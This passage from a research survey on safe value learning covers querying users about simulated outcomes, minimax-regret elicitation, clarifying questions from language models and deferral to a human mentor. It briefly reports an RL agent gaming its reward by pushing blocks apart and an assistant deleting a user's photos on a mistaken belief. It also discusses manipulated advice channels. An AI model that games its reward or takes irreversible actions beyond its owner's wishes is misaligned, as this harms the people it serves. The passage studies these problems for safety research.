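Car racing was a harder test because the agent had to learn its world model from images. ReQueST earned more reward than both baselines even though training and test conditions were the same. The baselines' queries covered a narrow range of situations and rarely showed the car off the road, so they provided little information about what was unsafe. Removing the trajectories with the lowest predicted reward lowered ReQueST's performance more than removing any of the other three kinds, so much of its advantage came from deliberately generating simulated accidents.

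### Human labellers in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. Their agent collects apples in a three-dimensional game. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the researchers trained the world model on their recordings. Contractors labelled short clips from the world model by drawing a curve for each clip that showed how good each moment was, which took only another 10 hours.

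The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events in training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena. The remaining unsafe events were all falls by contractors.

In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent pushed the blocks apart, which gave it a high reward for the rest of the episode, and barely collected any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of imagined clips, so the blocks could not affect it.

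These results need two qualifications. The contractors' curves rewarded the agent for being close to an apple, so the researchers had to add a hand-written bonus for eating it. They also told the contractors what to draw, with high values near an apple and negative values near danger. The experiment therefore tested whether people can pass on a goal they were given, whereas an assistant serving a real owner has to discover a goal the owner may never have put into words.

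### Later versions

Researchers have since tried to make the questions easier and shorten the wait. In *MoP-RL*, a method from *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), the user watches two simulated clips and chooses the better one.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that cannot act at all while it learns. It has only records of past behaviour, such as the treatment of patients in intensive care, and a person who can compare courses of action. For questions about the recorded cases, they prove that the loss from the agent's final policy is, with high probability, at most about

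A/√(recorded steps) + B/√(questions),

ignoring logarithms. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged. A is large if the records seldom contain what the best policy would do, so questions cannot make up for a treatment that doctors hardly ever tried.

The algorithm from Pace and colleagues uses questions about simulated cases instead. It makes optimistic assumptions when selecting questions, because a simulated mistake harms nobody, and pessimistic ones when selecting the final policy. This matches Kosoy's advice to be optimistic only where mistakes do little harm. Pace and colleagues also found it more efficient to ask questions that rule out candidate policies than to learn as much as possible about the reward.

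*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested ReQueST with real people in the car-racing game. The study's computer took more than three minutes to generate one 50-step clip. Producing the best ReQueST agent took about four hours of waiting and another 1 hour 42 minutes of labelling.

In their alternative, DROPJ, the user drives around in the learned simulator for five minutes and deliberately makes mistakes. The user then compares 500 pairs of clips from those drives, which takes about 66 minutes. For each pair, the user first marks whether either clip is unsafe, and the reward model gives more weight to preferences based on safety than to any others. The resulting car slowed down for turns and left the road less often than one trained on plain preferences, but it also covered less ground.

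### What the world model leaves out

These methods all postpone the agent's own actions, but the model still needs data from someone acting in the real world. Reddy and colleagues used random actions, which would be dangerous on a real road and disastrous in a photo archive. They suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead, and note that one model can serve many later tasks. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately included some unsafe driving in their recordings. For physical robots, they suggest controlled accidents, such as driving gently into foam barriers.

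An agent may be able to learn to avoid accidents without any recorded examples of them. Rahtz and colleagues discarded every recording in which a contractor had done something unsafe, retrained the world model and collected new judgements. The agent was about as safe as before. A person can mark an approach to the edge as bad even if no recording shows a fall. But some accidents have no gradual approach for a person to mark. In their example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip. Permanently deleting a photograph is similar because there is no intermediate stage.

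The model can also be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies. An agent that searches widely for the best plan is therefore likely to have plans available that look good only because the model is wrong. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of the problem.

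The user sees only what the model predicts, and so cannot correct such errors. In the Davidov case, a preview based on the agent's mistaken belief would have shown an empty folder disappearing, and Davidov would probably have approved it. Questions about hypothetical cases can resolve uncertainty about values, but the answers apply to the real action only if the agent has described that action's effects correctly.

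### Answers about things that haven't happened

Even with an accurate description, the user may answer wrongly. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by altering some answers at random. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ lost only a little performance. Wrong answers about pairs with an unsafe clip did far more damage. DROPJ partly withstood an error rate of up to 10% in these answers, but all the methods collapsed above about 15%. A designer who can check only some of the answers should therefore start with those to the safety questions.

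Random errors are also the easiest kind to fix. If the photo owner clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, the assistant can reduce the error rate to about 0.7% by asking three times and following the majority answer. But if 5% of owners misjudge how they would feel about losing the duplicates, they will give the same wrong answer all three times, and the error rate will stay at 5%. None of the experiments described here compared what people said about an imagined outcome with how they felt when it happened, so the size of this problem is unknown.

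Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise an unsafe situation when they see it, but warn that a future system might tamper with things in ways nobody can recognise. Reddy and colleagues expect similar trouble with tasks whose results take a long time to appear, such as a sequence of drug treatments.

The form of a question can also affect what a system learns from the answers. Kazantzidis and colleagues got a more cautious car when they asked about safety as well as preference than when they asked about preference alone. Both cars reflected the answers of someone who understood the task, and the method can't determine which car better reflected what that person wanted. Wording may have a similar effect. "Shall I clear out these duplicates?" seems likely to get more agreement than "Shall I permanently destroy these 40 photographs?", though both describe the same action.

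Answering questions also burdens people in ways that the number of queries may not reflect. The contractors in the apple experiment did extremely monotonous work for hours, and some reported mild motion sickness.

No finite set of questions covers everything that might happen after deployment. If the assistant tests its reward model on cases drawn at random from those it will encounter, and the owner agrees with the model every time, it needs about 600 cases to be 95% confident that the model is wrong less than 0.5% of the time, the limit for deleting without asking in the photo example. That confidence holds only while new cases resemble the tested ones. In the car-racing game, performance remained good when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road. When they changed both, performance fell sharply, apparently because the reward model had learned to associate grey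 with safety and green with danger.

### Deciding when enough has been asked

An older line of research on preference elicitation offers a rule for when to stop asking. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, assume that the system knows what its actions do but has no probabilities for its value hypotheses. It knows only which ones the user's answers have ruled out. Let V(a, u) be the expected value of action a under hypothesis u, and a*ᵤ the best action under u. The system chooses the action that achieves

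minimax regret = minₐ maxᵤ [V(a*ᵤ, u) − V(a, u)],

where u ranges over the hypotheses that remain. The expression in brackets is the regret of an action under one hypothesis. The system finds each action's largest regret, then takes the action for which this is smallest. For the photo assistant, the figures are:

| Action | Regret if clutter | Regret if keepsakes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
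| Delete | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Hide reversibly | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If it doesn't ask, the assistant should hide the photos, which guarantees that it loses at most 3. According to Wang and Boutilier, a system should keep asking until this maximum loss is acceptable or the next question would cost more than the expected improvement. Here an answer reduces the maximum loss from 3 to 0, so a question is worth asking if it costs 1 but not if it costs 4.

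The minimax regret calculation is the same whether the probability that the photographs are keepsakes is 10% or 0.1%. It therefore protects even the one owner in a thousand who treasures the photographs, whereas an assistant that maximised expected value would delete them.

But this criterion doesn't always choose the safe action. If deleting clutter were worth 300 instead of 10, the largest regret would be 200 for deleting, 293 for hiding and 300 for doing nothing, so an assistant that couldn't ask would delete. The criterion treats a missed benefit as just as bad as an equally large loss. It also gives far-fetched hypotheses as much influence as likely ones, so the result depends on which hypotheses the designer includes.

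Regan and Boutilier extended the method to decisions with several steps and simulated the users' answers. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, their system needed fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average to find a policy that it could prove was optimal. At that point, the ranges in which the rewards could lie still had 68% of their original total width. Another strategy, which always asked about the most uncertain reward, reduced this figure to 16% but was slower to find good policies. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, the system reduced regret to close to zero after asking about only 12% of the rewards.

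The questions can be hard to answer. Wang and Boutilier use standard gambles, in which the user chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes. In the photo example, an owner might have to choose between a certain outcome in which some keepsakes are hidden and a gamble with a 94% chance of the best result and a 6% chance of losing a batch for good. With the values assumed here, the owner should be almost indifferent, but few people could say so confidently.

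*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, uses simpler questions. A robot has to turn off a switch, but it doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move boxes that could hold fragile objects, or open certain doors. It changes nothing without permission. It first works out which permissions could affect its best route, which rules out asking about one of the boxes and one of the doors. If it may ask about only a few of the remaining items, it chooses them by minimax regret. A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, presents a method that asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

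Such guarantees hold for a fixed list of options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret for one set of policies generally doesn't hold for another. The paper therefore tries to estimate each person's values accurately enough to reuse them when the available policies change. The photo assistant might have asked enough to choose between deleting, hiding and doing nothing, but still not know whether it may put the pictures in a public album. Asking only about the current options saves the owner time, but the assistant has to ask again whenever it gains a new ability.

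### Starting from text and records

A system can learn a lot about people from books, films, the internet and other existing material before it asks them anything. Starting with this material is one response to the worry that a value learner might harm people in order to learn about them. The system would have learned roughly what counts as harm before it interacted with anyone, and if it remained suitably uncertain, it could then learn the rest safely.

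One objection is that the system is not yet aligned while it is reading, and might act on poorly understood values before it finishes. Designers could keep it weak at first and expand its abilities and its contact with people in stages. This works only if its abilities don't jump unexpectedly between stages.

General material also provides little evidence about a particular person. The photo assistant might learn from it that nine owners in ten regard near-duplicates as clutter, which is the probability it started with. To delete without asking, it must lower the probability of keepsakes from 10% to 0.5%. By Bayes' rule, this takes evidence about 22 times as likely from an owner who sees clutter as from one who sees keepsakes. A record of the owner throwing away many similar pictures might be strong enough. The folder in which the owner had kept every duplicate was evidence for keepsakes.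 Records can therefore reduce the number of questions, but they may also show that a question is more necessary than it seemed.

### Clarifying questions from language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so they start out knowing a good deal about what people generally want. But they often lack the details that a particular user left out. Several studies from 2026 examine whether models ask for these details.

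Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 task variants and supplied it at different points while an agent was working. In a set of tasks that involve using software tools, the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded was:

| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
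|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns the goal a third of the way through a task has already lost most of the benefit of knowing it. Learning about a missing data source is less urgent early on, perhaps because the agent can find some of the information by looking around, but a very late answer leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The exact figures are uncertain because there are only 5 to 28 cases for each kind of missing information.

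The researchers then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50%, too late to be of much use if the goal was unclear. All three models are now several generations old.

Agents need to ask useful questions at the right times, not just ask more often. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with instructions alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They trained a model with one reward for asking only when a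 request is ambiguous and another for questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly scores a question by how far the reply moves the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal.

Training can also reduce the number of questions a model needs to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to focus on questions that are relevant to a programming task and that the user can probably answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Both this study and the experiments by Gulati and colleagues used simulated users, so neither measured how real people respond to interruptions.

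*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes between agents that ask about an unclear request, agents that state an assumption and carry on, and agents that don't notice the request is unclear. Stating an assumption is often best for a written report, since the reader can object and request another version. But an owner who reads the assumption after the photographs are gone can't get them back by objecting.

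*CLEAT* (2026), a more recent training method, gets a model to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest rate among the methods compared. When clear instructions are included, the model judges correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases. It still acts without asking on about one vague instruction in seven. That may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts text, but one that can permanently delete files needs another safeguard for vague requests it mistakes for clear ones.

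## Handing risky decisions to a human mentor

Under deferral, an assistant acts when it is confident and otherwise lets a human mentor act, rather than asking the mentor a question and acting on the answer. It then learns from what the mentor does. The photo owner, for example, would sort a batch the assistant was unsure about while the assistant watched, and the assistant would later handle similar batches alone.

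Having the mentor choose and carry out the action takes more of their time than asking for a yes or no, but they don't have to judge a machine's proposal. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, yet would never carry out anything so complicated and unfamiliar themselves. For example, an owner who wouldn't write a clean-up script they can't read might still approve one that a machine proposed.

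### A mentor who alone knows the rewards

Vanessa Kosoy's 2017 post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that doesn't know how the world works or what is valuable in it. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, knows both. In each round the agent either acts or delegates to the mentor, and when it delegates it sees which action the mentor took. The agent never sees a reward, and the world may contain traps. This setting is a special case of an assistance game.

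The delegation rule depends on two numbers. One is t, the planning horizon, which is roughly the number of rounds the agent cares about. The other is β, which measures how rational the mentor is. For each action, the agent uses its posterior to estimate how much long-term value it would lose compared with the best action. It acts alone if it can find an action with an expected loss below

1 / (β × t^(1/3)),

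and otherwise delegates. Losses here are fractions of all the value available. The cube root balances two sources of loss:

- The agent acts alone in most of the t rounds and loses up to the threshold each time, for a total of about t^(2/3)/β.
- It delegates in about t^(2/3) rounds and loses about 1/β each time because the mentor is imperfect, which gives the same total.

Ignoring constants, the agent delegates about 100 times over 1,000 rounds and about 10,000 times over a million, so the delegation rate falls from 10% to 1%. The total loss tends to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

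That condition on β is very demanding. A mentor can meet it by choosing each action with a probability that falls exponentially with β times the value the action would lose. In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a trap that ends all future reward, another wastes the round, and a third earns a reward of 1. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 and β is 100, which is borderline for the condition. Entering the trap loses nearly all the value, so the mentor does it with a probability of about e^−100, or 4 × 10^−44. Wasting a round loses only a thousandth of the value, so the mentor does that 47.5% of the time and takes the best action 52.5% of the time.

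The mentor may therefore often cause small losses but must almost never cause large ones. Always delegating to this mentor would earn the agent only about half the available reward. The agent does better by watching until it can tell which action the mentor takes most often, then repeating that action forever.

One reader objected that such a mentor still has some chance of falling into the trap. If that chance is p, the expected loss over t rounds is about p × t, which is linear regret. Kosoy replied that the mentor's policy depends on the horizon and becomes more careful as more is at stake, so p tends to zero and p × t grows more slowly than t.

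The reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't describe people well. Someone may take more care over a decision that matters for twenty years than one that matters for a week, but accidental clicks don't become exponentially rarer as the stakes rise. If an owner presses the wrong button once in 10,000 batches, the risk to each batch is one in 10,000, no matter how long they would have enjoyed the photographs.

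Kosoy calls the assumption about the mentor unrealistically strong, and relaxes one part of it by allowing a mentor who has beliefs about how the world works but doesn't know. If the agent is right to treat those beliefs as well calibrated, it ends up acting about as well as possible from the mentor's point of view. She considers this arguably the best anyone can expect.

The theorem also allows for "corrupt" states, in which someone has manipulated or replaced the mentor or sabotaged the channel that carries the advice. The agent must be able to avoid such states for a long time without giving up much value. The mentor must avoid them as if everything afterwards would go as badly as possible. Kosoy thinks this is stricter than necessary, since by the time corruption occurs the agent may have learned enough to detect it and carry on alone.

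### Posterior sampling with a safety check

A follow-up post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, lets the agent observe rewards and in return requires less of the mentor. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a mentor sane if they never take an action that destroys long-term value and take a best action with at least some minimum probability. For example, a mentor could be sane while taking a best action only one time in twenty, as long as their other actions did not destroy long-term value.

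Each hypothesis now covers both how the world works and what the mentor might do in each situation. The algorithm is posterior sampling with two additions. First, the agent picks the best action under the hypothesis it has sampled, but delegates to the mentor if the mentor would never take that action under at least one remaining hypothesis. Second, after each update, the agent discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the agent delegated, the update also uses the mentor's choice.

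The check works because a sane mentor never enters a trap. If the mentor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, the action is safe under all of them. The agent takes a calculated risk when it discards unlikely hypotheses, but without discarding any, it would keep delegating because of far-fetched possibilities. With the discard threshold η at 1%, an assistant that was 99.5% sure the photos were clutter would delete them without consulting anyone.

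Kosoy proves that over a horizon of length t, regret grows at most as t^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most as about t^(1/4). Making the horizon 16 times as long therefore multiplies the bound on regret by 8 and roughly doubles the bound on delegations. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and having a hundred times as many hypotheses multiplies both bounds by more than a thousand.

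The theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward for each state, so it is uncertain only about the effects of its actions. The check can also work with hypotheses about values. Suppose the photo owner always does what is best for them, and sorting a batch carries a penalty of 1 for them, the same as answering a question. If the assistant draws the clutter hypothesis, it selects deletion, which an owner of keepsakes would never choose. If it draws the keepsakes hypothesis, it selects doing nothing, which an owner who saw clutter would never choose. Either way, it hands the first batch to the owner and learns which hypothesis is true. Its long-run regret is 1, compared with 21 for ordinary posterior sampling, and no owner loses a keepsake. As the second case shows, the check can trigger delegation even when the selected action is harmless, because it depends only on what the mentor would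 never do, not why.

MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the research institute where Kosoy was an associate, describes results that she left out of the paper itself. Under certain assumptions, the agent never lets anyone tamper with its rewards or its advice, and its protection from traps also covers harmful changes to itself. In another variant, the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor could not mitigate alone. The 2019 theorem doesn't cover that case, because if a disaster could strike at any moment, every delay risks permanent loss, and only a mentor who already took the best countermeasures would count as sane.

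### Deferring when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee in response to their theorem that agents which try everything end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee can operate in any computable environment, and it observes its rewards. It has one posterior over environments and another over the policies its human mentor might be following. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under its posterior over environments, and it explores only by deferring to the mentor.

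How often it defers depends on how much it expects to learn. Let Vₘ,ₖ be the information it expected, k steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for m steps. Then

P(defer) = Σₘ Σₖ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, c × Vₘ,ₖ / m),

where m runs over all stretch lengths, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and c sets how readily the agent defers. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability. The agent has to consider long stretches because some lessons emerge only after several steps. Counting expectations from recent steps gives the mentor a fair chance of staying in charge for a whole stretch.

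Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring tends to zero and its value becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds because the agent starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept deferring at some minimum rate, it would keep expecting to learn at some minimum rate, and would eventually gain more information than there was to gain. The second holds because, once the agent learns almost nothing from watching the mentor, its predictions about the mentor's policy must be nearly right, so it would notice if its own plan were worse and would switch.

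Other agents explored the grid of rewards and traps until they were trapped. In the same grid, Mentee had a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did, although it lost time walking back to the rewards after the mentor led it away.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it may generalise badly and cause a disaster. The performance guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares Mentee's performance with how the mentor would do starting from the situation Mentee has already reached.

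The deferral formula also contains no term for harm. Suppose the owner's choice would settle whether the photos are keepsakes. If the probability that they are is 0.4% instead of 10%, there is about a twelfth as much to learn, so Mentee defers about a twelfth as often, unless the cap of 1 applies. This is true whether a wrong deletion loses 200 photos or 20,000, because the stakes affect only what Mentee does when it acts alone.

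### Assuming the worst among plausible worlds

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent itself more cautious. An agent with 95% pessimism lists its hypotheses about the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those hypotheses.

In the photo example, the clutter hypothesis has a probability of only 90%, so the agent must also consider the hypothesis that the photos are keepsakes. The worst cases are then −200 for deleting, −2 for hiding and 0 for doing nothing, so it leaves the photos alone. With 85% pessimism, it would consider only the clutter hypothesis and delete them.

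An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it needs a mentor. At each step it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever every available policy has a worst-case value of 0, the lowest possible, since rewards range from 0 to 1.

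Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and defers with a probability that tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a result about safety. Take any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a picture of the owner's mother. If q is the level of pessimism, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − q) / w.

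Here w is the starting probability of an imaginary world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. Before the event, the evidence fits both worlds equally well, so it cannot rule out the imaginary one. If q is high enough, the imaginary world stays on the agent's list. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers.

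This reverses the argument about agents that try everything. The agent now cannot dismiss a world in which the first try leads to hell.

If w is one in 10,000 and q is 99.9999%, the agent avoids causing the event with probability at least 99% over its lifetime. If w is one in ten million, the same q gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first N actions, so that the true world gains probability before the agent takes over.

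Designers don't have to list the bad events in advance, or even be able to describe them. But the theorem applies to good events too, so the agent avoids unprecedented improvements just as much. The protection also depends on how specifically an event is described. Once the owner has deleted a photograph, deleting photographs has a precedent, though deleting a picture of the owner's mother may not. Protecting against a more specific event usually requires more pessimism, because the imaginary world involved is more complicated and so has a lower starting probability.

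The agent does more than imitate the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Imitation may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model does not reliably prevent undesired behaviour if that model merely predicts what a trusted person would do.

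The pessimistic agent is an idealisation. Computing its posterior is practical only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as a model for other agents to approximate.

### When an agent can stop asking

Neither of these agents has a limit on how many times it will defer. Plaut and colleagues (2024) provide one without using a posterior. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. An action's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes a payoff, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

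The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from a similar situation increases the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations. They call this assumption local generalisation.

Even with this assumption, their first theorem shows that worst-case regret tends to 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than time. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To prevent this, the agent must keep asking at a steady rate forever.

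The proof constructs a world with too many unrelated cases. Suppose there are a million rounds, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and L is 1. Suppose also that the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe. The wrong action has a risk of 1 in 20,000 at the middle of a section and none at its edges, so its risk averages 1 in 40,000 across the section. Similar situations therefore have similar risks, but an answer about one section reveals nothing about the next.

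An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, where it has to guess. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal. For example, an owner might delete any picture whose similarity to another exceeds some cut-off. Each answer then narrows down where the cut-off lies, whereas answers in the world with 10,000 sections never add up to a rule. For such a class, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both tend to zero as T grows. It works as follows:

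- The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, draws one according to the weights, and considers the action it recommends.
- It sometimes asks at random, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer.
- It also asks if the mentor has never taken the recommended action in a sufficiently similar situation.
- Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm each one can do. The random questions keep mistakes rare. The similarity test keeps each mistake cheap, because the agent only ever copies an action that the mentor has taken somewhere nearby. Suppose a single number describes each situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the figures are:

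| Rounds | Mistakes | Risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3% |

Longer runs have a lower total risk because the algorithm is given the run's length in advance and uses a stricter similarity test when the run is longer. The harder part of the proof shows that this test doesn't make the agent ask the mentor too many questions. Roughly, each answer makes the surrounding situations familiar, so the agent gradually runs out of unfamiliar ones.

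The agent never uses payoffs, so it would behave the same way whatever the catastrophe was. The guarantee therefore holds for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalisation. An assistant could follow this algorithm without knowing why the owner keeps some photographs.

### Earning rewards in a world with irreversible actions

A useful assistant has to do more than avoid catastrophe. A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions, in which the agent also has to earn rewards. It compares the total rewards the mentor and the agent earn when they start from the same state and each follow their own path. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

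The proof builds up the algorithm in stages. It starts with a standard learner that sees the right answer every round, limits it to occasional answers, and adds questions about unfamiliar situations. The last stage needs no change to the algorithm. Regret splits into two parts:

- Action-based regret is the reward the agent loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states it actually visits.
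- State-based regret is what it loses by ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached.

To bound the second part, Plaut and colleagues treat leaving the mentor's path as if it were the catastrophe in the earlier problem. Leaving the path can forfeit up to T rounds of reward, but the total chance of leaving it tends to zero as T grows. Total regret is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem, and so grows more slowly than T. If n numbers describe each situation, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

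T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

If one number describes each situation, the bound works out to about 32,000 questions in a million rounds. With ten numbers, it is about 530,000, and the rate of asking doesn't fall to 10% until round 10^22. Real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds barely sublinear and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent existing examples at the start so that the mentor doesn't have to cover everything.

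The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of similarity, which is a major open problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. The photo assistant has the same problem. Two portraits may match in almost every pixel, but one might be the last picture of a parent. An assistant that compared pixels would treat that portrait as familiar and not ask the mentor.

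### What each method assumes

| Method | What the mentor must know or do | How often the agent hands over | Does the agent observe rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | Know the rewards and the environment, or have calibrated beliefs about the environment; make costly errors exponentially rarely | About t^(2/3) times over a horizon of t | No |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never enter a trap; sometimes take a best action | About t^(1/4) times | Yes |
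| Mentee | Explore safely; otherwise any policy the agent considers possible | Probability tends to zero, with no stated rate | Yes |
| Pessimistic agent | Not cause the harmful event; otherwise any policy the agent considers possible | Probability tends to zero, with no stated rate | Yes |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follow a fixed, almost always safe policy from a known, learnable class | About T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)) times in T rounds | No |
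| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class; the agent only matches its rewards | About T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)) times | No |

The last column matters most for learning values. A system that serves a person often cannot observe how satisfied they are, so it cannot use the three methods in the middle of the table unless somebody supplies a reward signal. The other three learn from the mentor's choices alone. Delegative inverse reinforcement learning infers what is valuable from those choices and can surpass the mentor, but it only works if the mentor has near-perfect judgement about large losses. The methods from Plaut and colleagues work with a worse mentor but are only guaranteed to do about as well as that mentor.

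### Mentors who err, tire or are unavailable

Handing over a decision replaces the agent's errors with the mentor's. Suppose a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 decisions on average. The risk of at least one fatal mistake is then 0.1% over ten delegations and 63% over 10,000. An agent that delegates less often can therefore be safer and less of a nuisance, if it judges correctly when to act alone.

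A mentor's mistake can also mislead the agent about later decisions. Kosoy's 2019 algorithm assumes that a sane owner never deletes keepsakes. If the owner deletes one batch by accident, the assistant permanently assigns zero probability to the hypothesis that the batches are keepsakes, and it deletes the rest itself. In the algorithms from Plaut and colleagues, one wrong answer makes the agent treat the same action as familiar in every similar situation. A designer could reduce this danger by modeling the mentor as someone who occasionally makes mistakes, but the agent would then need more evidence and more of the mentor's time.

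The available mentor may also be the wrong person to ask. An agent that had deferred to Nick Davidov would have learned what he would do with his wife's photographs, but not what she wanted. The theorems rest on the assumption that the mentor's choices reflect the interests of whoever bears the loss. Regret measured against a reckless mentor is also uninformative, because an equally reckless agent would have zero regret.

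Tiredness can also break Plaut and colleagues' assumption that the mentor follows a fixed policy, because someone who has sorted 300 batches may treat the next one differently from the first. Most of the theorems also include no penalty for using the mentor's time, although *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for one on each delegation. Requests tend to cluster early, when everything is unfamiliar. In the million-round example with one number per situation, 100,000 requests may be a small share of the total, but no single person could answer them all carefully.

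A mentor may also fail to understand the situation the agent hands over. Someone who acts sensibly when left alone might not know what to do with a nuclear reactor that an AI system had half built. One proposed remedy is a diary in which mentor and agent both record their reasoning. A sensible mentor wouldn't start building a reactor without an explanation of how it works, so an agent that learned from this mentor wouldn't either. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a theorem.

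Finally, there may be no mentor to ask. A surgeon can supervise a surgical robot, and a driver can sit behind the wheel of a self-driving car, but few people will watch an AI assistant tidy files overnight. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a high-stakes application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) instead studies an agent that has no mentor and can abstain.

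## Acting cautiously, or not at all, when values are uncertain

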